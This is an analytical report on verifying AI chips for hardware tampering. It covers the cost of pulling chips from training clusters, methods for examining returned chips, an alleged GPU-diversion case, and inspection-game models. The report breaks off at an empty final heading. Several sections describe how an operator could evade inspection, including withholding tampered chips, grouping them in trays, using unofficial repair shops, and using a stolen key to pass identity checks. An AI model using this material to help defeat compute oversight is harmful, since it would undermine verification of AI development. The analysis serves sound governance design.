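In a synchronized training job, every GPU does its share of a calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. If one GPU drops out, the whole job halts, and the remaining GPUs usually can't continue without it. As Lao, Gao and colleagues explain in *TrainMover* (2024), engineers divide a model in a way tuned for a particular number of GPUs, and spreading the work over fewer can slow the job down or exhaust the chips' memory.

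The operator therefore swaps in a healthy server and restarts everything from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Lao and colleagues obtained average restart times from a large cloud provider for jobs on 8,192 GPUs. Stopping the job took half a minute, finding healthy servers took a minute and a half, and loading the checkpoint, reconnecting the GPUs and warming them up took about four and a half minutes. Those six and a half minutes waste about 880 GPU-hours, worth roughly $2,400 at the mid-October price of $2.74 per H100-hour in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

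A failure also destroys any work done since the last checkpoint. Kim and colleagues measured an 88-second recovery on 64 GPUs, of which 53 seconds went on repeating lost work. Operators can avoid this loss in a planned removal by waiting for the next checkpoint. The wait can be short. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives a checkpoint interval of 250 seconds for a Meta cluster.

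### Standbys and spares

Operators keep healthy machines in reserve so that jobs don't have to wait for repairs. According to Lao and colleagues, Alibaba reserves 6% of the GPUs in each segment of its network, and ByteDance sizes its reserve using the 99th percentile of past failure rates. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft paper on training with newly introduced accelerators, reports a reserve of 3.37%.

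Reserves can be larger in rack-scale systems. Quirk and colleagues compared six arrangements for a Meta cluster with 72 GPUs per rack. The most productive one left eight GPUs idle in every rack and held back another 1.4% of capacity as spare racks. It was more productive partly because the working GPUs received the idle ones' share of the power. If inspectors drew chips at random from such a cluster, at least one in nine would be an idle spare that could be removed without stopping a job.

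Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, simulate how these reserves work together. Their model, developed at the University of British Columbia and Meta, runs one job on 4,096 servers and has three layers of reserves:

- Warm standbys are already assigned to the job and can replace a failed server without a new round of scheduling. The default number is 16.
- Other servers in the working pool are switched on and waiting, but the scheduler has to assign them first.
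- Servers in the spare pool run other work, which the operator must interrupt before using them.

A failed server first goes through automated testing and repair, which takes two hours on average in the default settings. If that is not enough, it goes to a technician for an average of two days. In the model, 40% of automated repairs and 20% of manual ones appear to succeed but leave the fault in place. These values are illustrative and do not describe Meta's actual clusters.

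Pattabiraman and colleagues found that a working pool of 4,160 servers was large enough, which is 64 more than the job needs, although their paper also gives the surplus as 32. Changing the average manual repair time from one day to three made little difference to the total training time. The time needed to restart the job after each failure mattered much more. If real clusters behave the same way, removing a chip at random would disrupt training mainly by stopping the job, and an inspector could then keep the chip for an extra day or two without noticeably slowing the training further, as long as the reserves don't run out.

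### Shortening the stoppage

According to Salpekar and colleagues, even a well-run restart of a training job on 100,000 GPUs can take up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job would spend only 44% of its time on useful training.

In a test on about 98,000 H100s, Meta divided the training job into 12 groups of 8,192, each training a complete copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails in this setup, only its group restarts, and the others continue. The returning group copies the current model from a working group and contributes nothing to the next exchange of results, which brings it back in line with the rest.

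In the test, all the groups still stalled for about three minutes when Meta shut one down, and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The paper's figure of three minutes for the whole process seems to depend on fixing two problems that added 90 seconds, and Meta has not yet repeated the test at full scale with those fixes. If the whole process took three minutes, useful training time would rise to 80%.

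A planned removal can interrupt a job for much less time than a failure because the replacement can get ready first. In the system built by Lao and colleagues, the incoming server loads its software and rehearses a training step using recorded data while the job continues. The job then pauses while the outgoing server copies its current state directly to the replacement. On 1,024 GPUs, the pause lasted about 20 seconds, compared with nearly 300 for an ordinary restart. Lao and colleagues expect a similar pause in larger jobs because only the departing server's connections change, but they haven't tested this beyond 1,024 GPUs.

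Operators with less automated recovery would lose more time to each interruption. At the start of Microsoft's project, when staff handled recovery by hand, jobs took an average of two and a half hours to resume, compared with less than 10 minutes four months later.

### Three ways to obtain a chip

An inspector could examine a chip that technicians have already removed for repair, take another chip from a server they have opened anyway, or have a healthy chip removed from a running server.

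| Cost | Chip already removed | Extra chip from an opened server | Healthy chip from a running server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost computing time | None beyond the original failure | A slightly longer repair for one server | A stoppage of the job, plus the server's time out of use |
| Labor | The inspection | The inspection and a second swap | The inspection, and draining, opening and retesting a server |
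| Spares | None beyond the repair | One more chip | One more chip, and a standby server during the swap |
| Shipping | Often covered by the vendor | One more part to send | A separate shipment |

Taking an extra chip from a server already opened for repair is a good compromise. The job has already moved to another machine, and in an eight-GPU H100 server the technician only lifts out a second module. But the operator needs a second replacement, and handling a working chip could damage it. When technicians replace a whole tray or baseboard, the additional chips come out with no extra work.

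Removing a healthy chip from a running server takes as much labor as a repair. If two people spent four hours on each removal, 300 removals a year would take 2,400 working hours, a little more than one full-time job. Shipping would also be a new expense, because a vendor's warranty doesn't cover the return of a part that works.

### What 300 removals would cost

Suppose that inspectors drew 300 working chips a year from the example fleet, enough for about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 tampered ones. Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day gives a baseline for comparison:

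2.3 × 12.5 × 365 ≈ 10,500 interruptions a year

If each of the 300 removals caused one interruption, the number of interruptions would rise by about 3%. Host maintenance alone caused 42 of the 678 interruptions that Meta counted, equivalent to about 650 a year in the example fleet. The operator would hardly notice a 3% increase because failure rates vary so much from month to month.

Larger jobs cost more to interrupt, so the worst case is a single job that uses the entire fleet. The table assumes that lost time costs $2.74 per GPU-hour and that inspectors remove the chips one at a time.

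| How the operator handles the removal | GPU-hours lost per chip | Value per chip | Share of the fleet's yearly capacity lost to 300 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the whole job (10 minutes) | 16,700 | $46,000 | 0.57% |
| Restarts one group of 12 (3-minute stall for the rest) | 6,000 | $16,000 | 0.20% |
| Prepares the replacement first (20 seconds) | 560 | $1,500 | 0.02% |

Inspecting a chip that has already been removed could save up to $46,000 in computing time, or nearly $14 million a year for 300 chips. But the operator could also avoid most of this expense while still allowing random removals.

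The simplest way to reduce disruption is to remove chips in batches. If inspectors drew 25 chips a month and the operator replaced all the affected servers in one restart, there would be 12 stoppages a year instead of 300. Even with full restarts, the loss would fall to about 0.02% of the fleet's capacity. Lao and colleagues found that moving a third of a job's machines at once paused the job for no longer than moving 4% of them, although they tested this on small jobs.

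Operators could also delay a removal until something else interrupts the job. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance's engineers hold non-urgent software updates until the next failure and apply them during the recovery, with a default limit of 24 hours. With 10,500 interruptions a year, a job using the whole example fleet would stop about every 50 minutes, so a removal would rarely have to wait long. However, the wait would give a dishonest operator some warning unless someone watched the server in the meantime.

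Routine maintenance offers a similar opportunity. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", which take a few servers out of production at a time and apply all pending upgrades, eventually reaching the whole fleet. An inspector could select a chip for inspection once its server is out of production. The operator sets the schedule, so the inspector would also have to check that every server is included.

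Many removals would not affect a giant job. Meta's training jobs in 2024 ranged from single-GPU jobs lasting a couple of minutes to jobs running across thousands of servers. A large operator with good automation could therefore probably tolerate random removals. The case for starting with repairs is stronger for an operator with few spares, slow recovery or one job that fills most of its fleet.

### The costs that remain

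Inspecting a returned chip still delays its repair and reuse. If inspectors examined all 4,000 chips that the example fleet replaces each year and kept each for five days, they would hold about 55 at any time. That is a small number for a large vendor, but customers would wait longer for replacements if the vendor had no other stock. An examination that destroyed the chip would permanently remove it from the vendor's stock.

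Replacements may already be scarce. *SIGMA* identifies the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule as the main limit on how quickly Microsoft could repair a server. Rental prices for newer chips also suggest strong demand. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. This is only one price index, though, and a high rental price is weak evidence that repair parts are scarce.

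Random removals would leave few chips missing at any one time. If each of the 300 chips were away for 30 days, about 25 would be absent at once, compared with 6,000 in reserve if the example fleet followed Alibaba's 6% rule. But the operator would need suitable loose chips, not only spare servers. Without them, a server missing one GPU might have to sit idle, and in that case 25 absent chips would put 200 out of use.

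Operators may worry more about confidentiality than about any of this. The model in a GPU's main memory disappears when the power goes off, but a chip can hold permanent records, such as its identity and a history of memory faults. On-chip safeguards would add records that the inspector needs to read, such as the weight fingerprints in Shavit's scheme, so an operator that erased everything before handing over a chip would also erase the evidence. An inspector who examined many chips could learn how heavily the operator uses its fleet and how often its hardware fails, which would interest a competitor or a rival government.

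Some customers take this risk seriously, since US federal agencies can pay Dell to let them keep failed GPUs. Other customers already return failed chips to the manufacturer, so inspection would newly expose those chips only to the inspector. Inspecting them at the manufacturer's site and reporting only whether they show signs of tampering would limit what anyone else learns.

An operator would normally expect to get a healthy chip back, but if it distrusts the inspector, it may suspect tampering and refuse to reinstall the chip. In the example, rejecting all 300 chips would mean buying replacements for 0.3% of the fleet each year. Warranty returns avoid this problem because the operator does not expect the old chip back.

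## What can an inspector learn from a returned chip?

An inspector can run destructive tests on a returned chip, such as grinding it away to photograph its circuits, that couldn't be run on a borrowed one. Few chips would be tested this way. It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes and save the slow ones for chips that look odd and a few others picked at random.

| Examination | What it can reveal | Does it work on a dead chip? | What the inspector compares it with |
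|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A swapped chip or a dummy | Only for printed markings | The manufacturer's records of serial numbers and keys |
| Firmware and logs | Unapproved firmware, missing or implausible records | Sometimes, if they are in a separate memory chip | Approved firmware and the operator's own records |
| Visual inspection | Opened packages, resoldering, added or missing parts | Yes | A sound board of the same version |
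| X-ray or CT scan | Hidden wires, altered joints, drilled holes | Yes | Scans of a sound board of the same version |
| Hardware fingerprint | A different chip using a copied identity | No | Measurements of the same chip from before its sale |
| Destructive imaging | Changes to the circuits themselves | Yes | The design file, or a sound chip to destroy |

Electronics laboratories routinely use visual and X-ray inspection, but there appears to be no published test of how reliably these methods detect tampering on a modern AI accelerator. The best experiments concern fingerprints and destructive imaging.

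### Identity

A sticker with the right serial number is weak evidence that the hardware is genuine. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing NVIDIA GPUs to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and claimed to be their end user. The defendants allegedly filled its warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China.

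The dummies were allegedly on display when the manufacturer audited the company in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on dummies and their boxes. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates that inspection to December 2025 and says that, according to the indictment, one defendant also arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

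Most of this remains an allegation. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for the server maker Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is now set for March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

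An inspector should identify a returned chip by reading the number burned into its silicon and having the chip sign a fresh random message with its secret key. A label is not enough, because someone could put a genuine one on a replica, which can't start up or respond to queries. A serial number stored elsewhere on the board is also weaker evidence, because someone could copy it or move the part that holds it.

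Someone with a stolen key could pass this test from another device, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the key as the main security issue for location checks. Electronic checks also can't distinguish a dead chip from a dummy, because neither responds. The inspector then has to rely on printed markings, which are easier to fake, and on X-rays to confirm that the package contains the right kind of chip.

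Identity checks on returns are better at exposing swapped chips than smuggled ones. NVIDIA told Fortune that it provides no service or support for illegally diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*), so a smuggler would have little reason to send it a failed chip under the chip's real identification number.

### Firmware and logs

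If the chip still works, the inspector can install it in a clean test server and have it produce a signed report of its firmware version. A chip that has been tampered with could report a false version, so reading the stored firmware directly and comparing it with the manufacturer's approved copy is safer. Many boards keep firmware in a separate memory chip, which an inspector may be able to read even if the GPU no longer works.

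An inspector can find indirect evidence of tampering where a chip's logs contradict other information about it. If the operator's records show that a chip trained a declared model for 11 months but the chip's log covers only two, someone may have disabled or erased the log. A counter that has gone backward would also be suspicious, as would a long history of memory faults on a chip that the operator reported as an unused spare. The weight fingerprints in Shavit's scheme would allow a similar check.

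All of these can have innocent explanations. A support engineer may have updated the firmware while looking for the fault, and a failing memory chip can corrupt the records stored on it. Before calling a gap suspicious, the inspector needs the repair history, including every firmware update and every part that technicians replaced.

Today's chips keep logs designed for maintenance, not for enforcing rules. An inspector can read how many memory rows an H100 has remapped, but can infer almost nothing from that count about what model the chip was training. Until manufacturers add usage logs, examining a returned chip will mainly show whether its firmware is genuine.

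### Looking at and through the board

Physical tampering usually requires access to the chip or its connections, so an inspector can use a microscope to look for cut wiring, extra components, a lid that someone has removed and glued back, or solder that differs from the factory's. The chip doesn't need to be working, but a thorough inspection should take place in a laboratory that can remove the heatsink.

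The comparison board has to be the same version as the returned one. Manufacturers change suppliers and make small revisions during a product's life, so a capacitor that looks out of place may simply come from a later production run. An inspector could resolve many such cases by checking the manufacturer's list of approved parts for each version.

X-rays can show what is under the package, such as solder joints, buried wiring and drilled holes. A CT scan combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, which software can compare with a scan of a known-good board. The heatsink also interferes with X-ray inspection, because thick metal absorbs X-rays and blurs the image.

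Individual transistors are far too small for ordinary laboratory X-ray scanners to resolve. A scan might show that someone has drilled toward a circuit, but not what they did there. A large dose of X-rays can also corrupt some kinds of memory, so the inspector should copy the firmware and logs before scanning.

### Hardware fingerprints

No two chips come out of the factory exactly alike, and the differences can identify a chip even if someone has copied its key. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could tell apart nominally identical GPUs by small differences in the speed of their processing units. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested a related method on data-center chips.

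The fingerprinting program makes the processing units of a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the counter's value when it arrives, and the order of arrival differs from chip to chip. A starting number, called a seed, determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an operator can't record one answer and replay it when the seed changes.

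Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and used the other two as tests, matching each test to the closest record. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run. When they ran the program twice and used the better match, they were right every time.

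That result is promising, but the sample was very small. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean 60 wrong results among the example fleet's 4,000 returns. The test was also easier than an inspection because every chip in it was in the register. An inspector has to decide whether a chip matches its supposed record closely enough to be accepted at all. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, which makes it harder to set a threshold for accepting a match.

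Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life, at different temperatures or after transport. These are serious gaps for returned chips, which have been shipped and may be several years old. The fault that caused the return might also change the fingerprint.

The inspector's job is in one respect easier than Tee and Happel's. They want to check a chip's location remotely, so they have to guard against an operator speeding up the calculation or simulating the chip. An inspector who has the chip and runs the program on a trusted test server does not need to time the chip's answer.

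The manufacturer would have to record the fingerprints before sale, and chips already in use have no such record. A match would show only that this is the original chip. Someone could still have altered a circuit that doesn't affect the fingerprint.

### Photographing the circuits

The most thorough examination destroys the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images can reveal small changes to a chip's logic cells, the standard blocks designers use to build digital circuits.

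The study used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The industry labels these generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for finer circuits. A "red team" made ten small changes to each chip's digital layout, so that the real chip no longer matched its design file. Some changes added a cell where the design had only filler, and others replaced one type of cell with another. The changes affected 40 of 3.4 million cells.

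A "blue team" then had to find the differences. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the layout.

| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Area examined | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours |
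| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips and caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that machine learning could probably catch the changes the team missed.

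AI accelerators are much larger than the 28 nm chip and have finer circuits. The main die of an H100, the piece of silicon that does the computing, measures about 814 square millimeters. At the speed achieved on that chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the die, and the software would raise roughly 300,000 false alarms. Faster microscopes and better software would help, but the H100's finer circuits would also need sharper images. An inspector would probably photograph only the safeguard's circuits. If those covered one square millimeter, photographing them would take about a day and a half, but the inspector would miss any changes elsewhere.

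Puschner and colleagues were looking for changes made before a chip reaches its user, for instance by a dishonest factory, so the blue team's success rate can't simply be applied to tampering by operators. An operator with a finished chip can't realistically add new logic cells. Cutting or joining wires is more plausible, but most of a chip's wiring lies in layers above the cells that the blue team photographed.

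Getting the design files is another obstacle, because they are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. NVIDIA would be reluctant to give them to an outside inspector, let alone a foreign government. Either the manufacturer would have to compare images of the returned chip with the design files, or the inspector would have to destroy a chip known to be good as well and compare images of the two.

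### False alarms from ordinary repairs

Scrapped chips are ideal for destructive tests because nobody loses a usable part. But a chip that ends up as scrap has usually had a hard life. Technicians may have reseated it, moved it to another server or tried to repair it, and then a carrier may have dropped the box. Many of the marks this leaves resemble tampering:

| What the inspector finds | Possible tampering | Possible innocent cause |
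|---|---|---|
| Fresh solder or heat marks | Someone changed a connection | A workshop replaced a failed part |
| Unfamiliar firmware | Someone bypassed a safeguard | A support engineer installed a test version |
| A gap in the log | Someone disabled logging | The memory failed, or the server lost power |
| A cracked package or broken seal | Someone opened it | Rough handling or shipping |
| No response to electronic checks | Someone destroyed the evidence | The fault that caused the return |

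The last row matters a lot because nobody has published how many returned accelerators are completely dead. On the Delta supercomputer, four of the six replaced GPUs would not start up, but an inspector could probably still have queried the other two.

Even a fairly accurate examination would produce mostly false alarms, because tampered chips are rare. Suppose that the quick checks flag 90% of the 40 or so tampered chips among the example fleet's 4,000 returns, and 5% of the others. They would flag 36 tampered chips and 198 untampered ones, so about 85% of the flags would be false alarms.

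A second, closer examination with the same error rates would reduce the suspects to about 32 tampered chips and 10 untampered ones, assuming its errors were independent of those in the first. If a legitimate repair left both an odd solder joint and an odd X-ray image, both examinations would wrongly flag the chip. An operator who had tampered with nothing would still have about 10 chips under suspicion every year.

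The manufacturer can measure the false-alarm rate before anyone relies on these checks. It could examine a few hundred returns from customers with no reason to tamper and record how often inspectors mistake ordinary wear for tampering. It could also mix in chips that its own engineers have altered to see how many the inspectors catch.

### Who altered the chip?

Proof that someone altered a chip doesn't show that the operator did, because the server maker, the carrier and the vendor's technicians have also handled the chip. A second-hand chip has had a previous owner. Even a replacement part may be refurbished, so it could have arrived at the data center with old repair marks.

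Better records would narrow down the possible causes of a mark on a returned board. The manufacturer could photograph and scan each board when it leaves the factory or a repair center, so that an inspector could see which marks are new. A seal applied at removal would help rule out the carrier as the cause. The operator should also be able to send its own expert, especially before a destructive test, which can't be repeated.

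A pattern across several returned chips is more convincing evidence of tampering than a mark on one. Vendors receive returns from many customers, so they can compare one operator's chips with everyone else's. An unusual joint that appears in all customers' returns probably comes from a factory or repair center, but one that appears only in a single operator's chips, and always next to the safeguard, is unlikely to be an accident. An operator that altered 1,000 chips would probably have used the same method on many of them, so several of its returned chips could carry the same marks.

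A single suspicious chip should therefore lead to more inspections before any accusation. The inspector could ask for the repair records, examine other chips from the same server and look at camera footage. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department released surveillance camera images to show who had prepared the dummy servers.

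## Can an operator keep tampered chips out of the returns?

An operator that has altered its own chips can usually keep them out of the returns, because it knows which ones they are and decides what to send back. In the example, this would cost a few million dollars a year, which is very little for a fleet of that size. Inspecting returns would then mostly catch the operator's mistakes, along with any tampering it doesn't know about.

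### The chance of finding a tampered chip

Suppose that tampered chips make up a fraction f of those the inspector examines, and that the examination catches a share d of them. Each examination then has a probability of fd of exposing tampering and 1 − fd of finding nothing. If the examinations are independent, the probability that n of them in a row find nothing is (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>. The probability of at least one discovery is therefore:

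1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>

In the example fleet, 1% of the chips are tampered. If the returns are representative and the examination detects every tampered chip, examining 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is tampered. If the examination detects only 80% of tampered chips, the chance is still 91%, and examining 375 chips would bring it back to 95%.

Shavit uses a formula of the same form, where f is the share of chips that took part in a forbidden training run and d is the chance that such a chip's log contains a fingerprint of the model. He assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, so after 30 days 95% of the chips involved would have at least one. To have a 90% chance of catching a year-long run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations somewhere among 100,000 H100s, an inspector would need 771 samples a year. A run 13 times as large would require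 only 60 samples a year.

Those numbers depend on the inspector drawing chips at random. With repairs, f is the tampered share of the returns, not of the fleet, and the operator can change that share. The table shows how the example changes if tampered chips come back less often than others, assuming a perfect examination.

| How often tampered chips come back, compared with others | Tampered chips returned each year | Chance of finding one in 300 returns | Chance of finding one in all 4,000 |
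|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 40 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| A tenth as often | 4 | 26% | 98% |
| A hundredth as often | 0.4 | 3% | 33% |
| Never | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If tampered chips came back at a hundredth of the normal rate, the inspector would have to examine about 30,000 returns for a 95% chance of finding one, and the example fleet would take seven and a half years to produce that many. If no tampered chips come back, f is zero and the inspector won't find one however many returns are examined.

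Delay matters too. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes the aim of inspection from the rules for nuclear safeguards, which is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". If returns were representative, a tampered chip would come back about every nine days. If tampered chips came back at a hundredth of the normal rate, the average wait would be two and a half years.

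If 300 examinations show no sign of tampering, an inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the returns are tampered. That estimate applies to the whole fleet only if the returned chips are representative of it.

### Honest and strategic bias

Some selection bias is honest, because genuine failures cluster by age, heat, workload and production batch.

Repair shops see an extreme version of this. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, cites industry sources in China who believe that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That would mean repairing 20% to 50% of chips a year, far more than the 0.5% to 9% that operators elsewhere seem to replace. Part of the gap may arise because many of the GPUs in China have run around the clock for years, and because the figures compare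 repairs with replacements. People in the repair trade also see mainly broken chips, which may distort their impression of how long a typical one lasts.

An inspector can correct for bias in the returns that isn't deliberate. If three-year-old chips are three times as likely to come back as new ones, the inspector can give each three-year-old chip a third of the weight of a new one, or examine equal numbers from each age group. This works as long as the inspector knows each chip's age and at least some chips of every age come back.

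Strategic bias arises when the operator chooses which chips to return based on whether they have been tampered with. The inspector can't correct for it in the same way, because that would require knowing which chips have been tampered with, which is what the inspection is meant to find out. Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar distinction between inspection games, where an adversary tries to hide a violation, and quality control, where nobody acts strategically. A manufacturer's failure analysis lab does quality control, since its customers usually want a replacement and have no reason to hide a bad solder joint.

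Withholding tampered chips would take little organization. The operator keeps a list of their serial numbers, and when a chip on the list fails, staff replace it from spares instead of returning it.

Returns would fall from 4,000 a year to 3,960. Even if every failure were independent, the yearly total would typically vary by about 63 from chance alone, so nobody would notice from the total that 40 chips were missing. The operator could also fill the gap by returning 40 working chips as faulty. Vendors already receive parts that pass every test, so a few more would not stand out. An inspector would have to account for each chip individually to discover that some were missing.

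Withholding a failed chip is also less conspicuous than obstructing a random inspection. Shavit points out that an operator who refuses to cooperate with inspectors gives them reason to suspect guilt, as does a company that refuses a financial audit. But an operator who doesn't return a failed chip hasn't refused anything, unless a rule required the return.

### What withholding costs

The operator's main expense is the free replacements it gives up. A server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States, according to *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. That is about $69,000 per GPU, including a share of the rest of the server. Replacing 40 chips a year would therefore cost about $2.75 million. The operator could get them by buying five extra servers and taking them apart.

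The tampered chips could do computing worth far more than the $2.75 million it would cost to withhold the failures. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026), gives a US rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November. At that price, renting 1,000 B300s for a year would cost $63 million, about 23 times as much. The market rent is only a stand-in for what a forbidden training run is worth to an operator.

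Withholding older tampered chips from returns may cost an operator nothing extra. Reuters' sources put NVIDIA's normal warranty at three years. After that, an operator without a support contract has to pay for replacements whether or not it has tampered with its chips.

Larger replaceable units make withholding more expensive. Suppose the example fleet used four-GPU trays and technicians always returned the whole tray. If the operator had put all 1,000 tampered chips in 250 trays, about 40 of those trays would fail each year, and withholding them would cost it 160 chips worth $11 million. If it had put one tampered chip in each of 1,000 trays, about 160 trays would fail each year, and withholding them would cost $44 million. An operator planning to evade inspection would therefore group its tampered chips together.

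Prices are also much higher in China, where US export controls prohibit sales of the best NVIDIA chips. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. At that price, 40 replacement chips (five servers) would cost $17 million.

These are asking prices in a market full of false offers. 财经杂志 follows a middleman who spent two months looking for B300 servers, met mostly other middlemen, and never completed a deal. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen told reporters that the B300 was out of stock and that buyers had to settle for older models. An operator buying in this market might badly want a warranty replacement, but NVIDIA can't legally provide one for restricted chips in China, so there is no official return process for an inspector to use.

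### Repair without the manufacturer

These owners have found other ways to get their chips repaired. Reuters found about a dozen small companies repairing NVIDIA's AI chips in China, mostly H100s and A100s, although the United States had banned exports of both in 2022. One company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was handling up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data center. Another company could repair up to 200 a month.

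At full capacity, the larger company could handle 6,000 chips a year, more than the example fleet's 4,000 failures. The 40 tampered chips would take it less than three days. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, so repairing all 40 would cost at most $112,000, a small fraction of the price of new ones. The second company charged about 10% of a GPU's original price.

The size of the repair trade suggests that using restricted chips without approved support is workable, at least for chip owners who have no alternative, although an NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that it is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". But the repair companies' figures come from their anonymous owners, and Reuters doesn't give a success rate or say how long the repairs last. The companies' services include repairing circuit boards, fixing memory faults and replacing broken parts, but a chip with a fault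 in its main processor may be beyond repair.

An operator that has tampered with a chip also takes a risk by sending it to an outside repair shop, because a technician working on the board might notice the alteration and report it. The operator could avoid this by hiring its own technicians with similar skills or by scrapping the chip.

### Why a predictable inspection invites avoidance

Researchers have studied this kind of evasion since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work on it. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following a rule that it has some incentive to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from ordinary statistical testing and explains that testing becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate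 the data to hide a violation. An operator does this when it chooses which failed chips the inspector sees.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example involving ticket inspectors. If they checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would bring in no fines, but if they checked nobody, passengers would have no financial reason to pay. The solution is to check at random, just often enough that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking 5% of passengers.

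Munich's fares and fines roughly fitted this formula, yet its ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks were not truly random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. Inspections limited to repair returns would be even easier to avoid, because the operator chooses which chips to send in.

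Avenhaus also works out when a state would obey an arms control treaty. Suppose it gains G from an undetected violation and loses P if inspectors catch it. It will obey if the probability of detection is greater than:

G ÷ (G + P)

If a state would lose twice as much from getting caught as it could gain from tampering, a detection probability of just over one-third is enough to deter it. If tampered chips come back at a hundredth of the normal rate, examining all 4,000 returns gives a 33% chance of detection, which falls just short. A 95% chance would deter a state unless the gain was at least 19 times the loss.

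However, the formula treats the probability of detection as fixed. The operator can reduce it to zero by withholding every tampered chip from repair returns, and then even an enormous penalty has no effect. The only deterrent left is the cost of withholding, $2.75 million a year in the example.

An inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and committing to it than by keeping the inspection plan secret. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus shows that it can lead the other party to obey even if the inspections sometimes raise false alarms. The inspector should announce how it will choose chips, but not which chips it will choose or when.

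*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) applies this to timing. In its model, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules while any visits remain, but can violate them freely after the last one.

Suppose the inspector has one visit to make in 12 months, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from getting away with it. Von Stengel's formula gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in the first month. If the inspector still hasn't come, the chance rises to 1 in 3 in the 11th month and to certainty in the 12th.

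The end of a warranty resembles the last visit in von Stengel's model, because the operator knows that the manufacturer will probably never see the chip again. But chip inspectors have an advantage, because a physical alteration usually stays in the chip for a later inspector to find, while a visit in the model catches only a violation that happens at the same time.

Avenhaus reports that in arms control models, the best inspection plan puts more effort where violators have more to gain, which is also where violations are concentrated. Operators gain from tampering with chips that are running, not broken ones. Inspecting only returns would leave the running chips unchecked, which is the main argument for also inspecting chips drawn at random from the whole fleet.

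Arms control officials have often criticized such models for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that we can show that obeying the treaty is a state's best choice only by working out what it could gain by cheating. Similarly, studying how an operator might withhold chips does not imply that most operators would.

### How tampered chips could still come back

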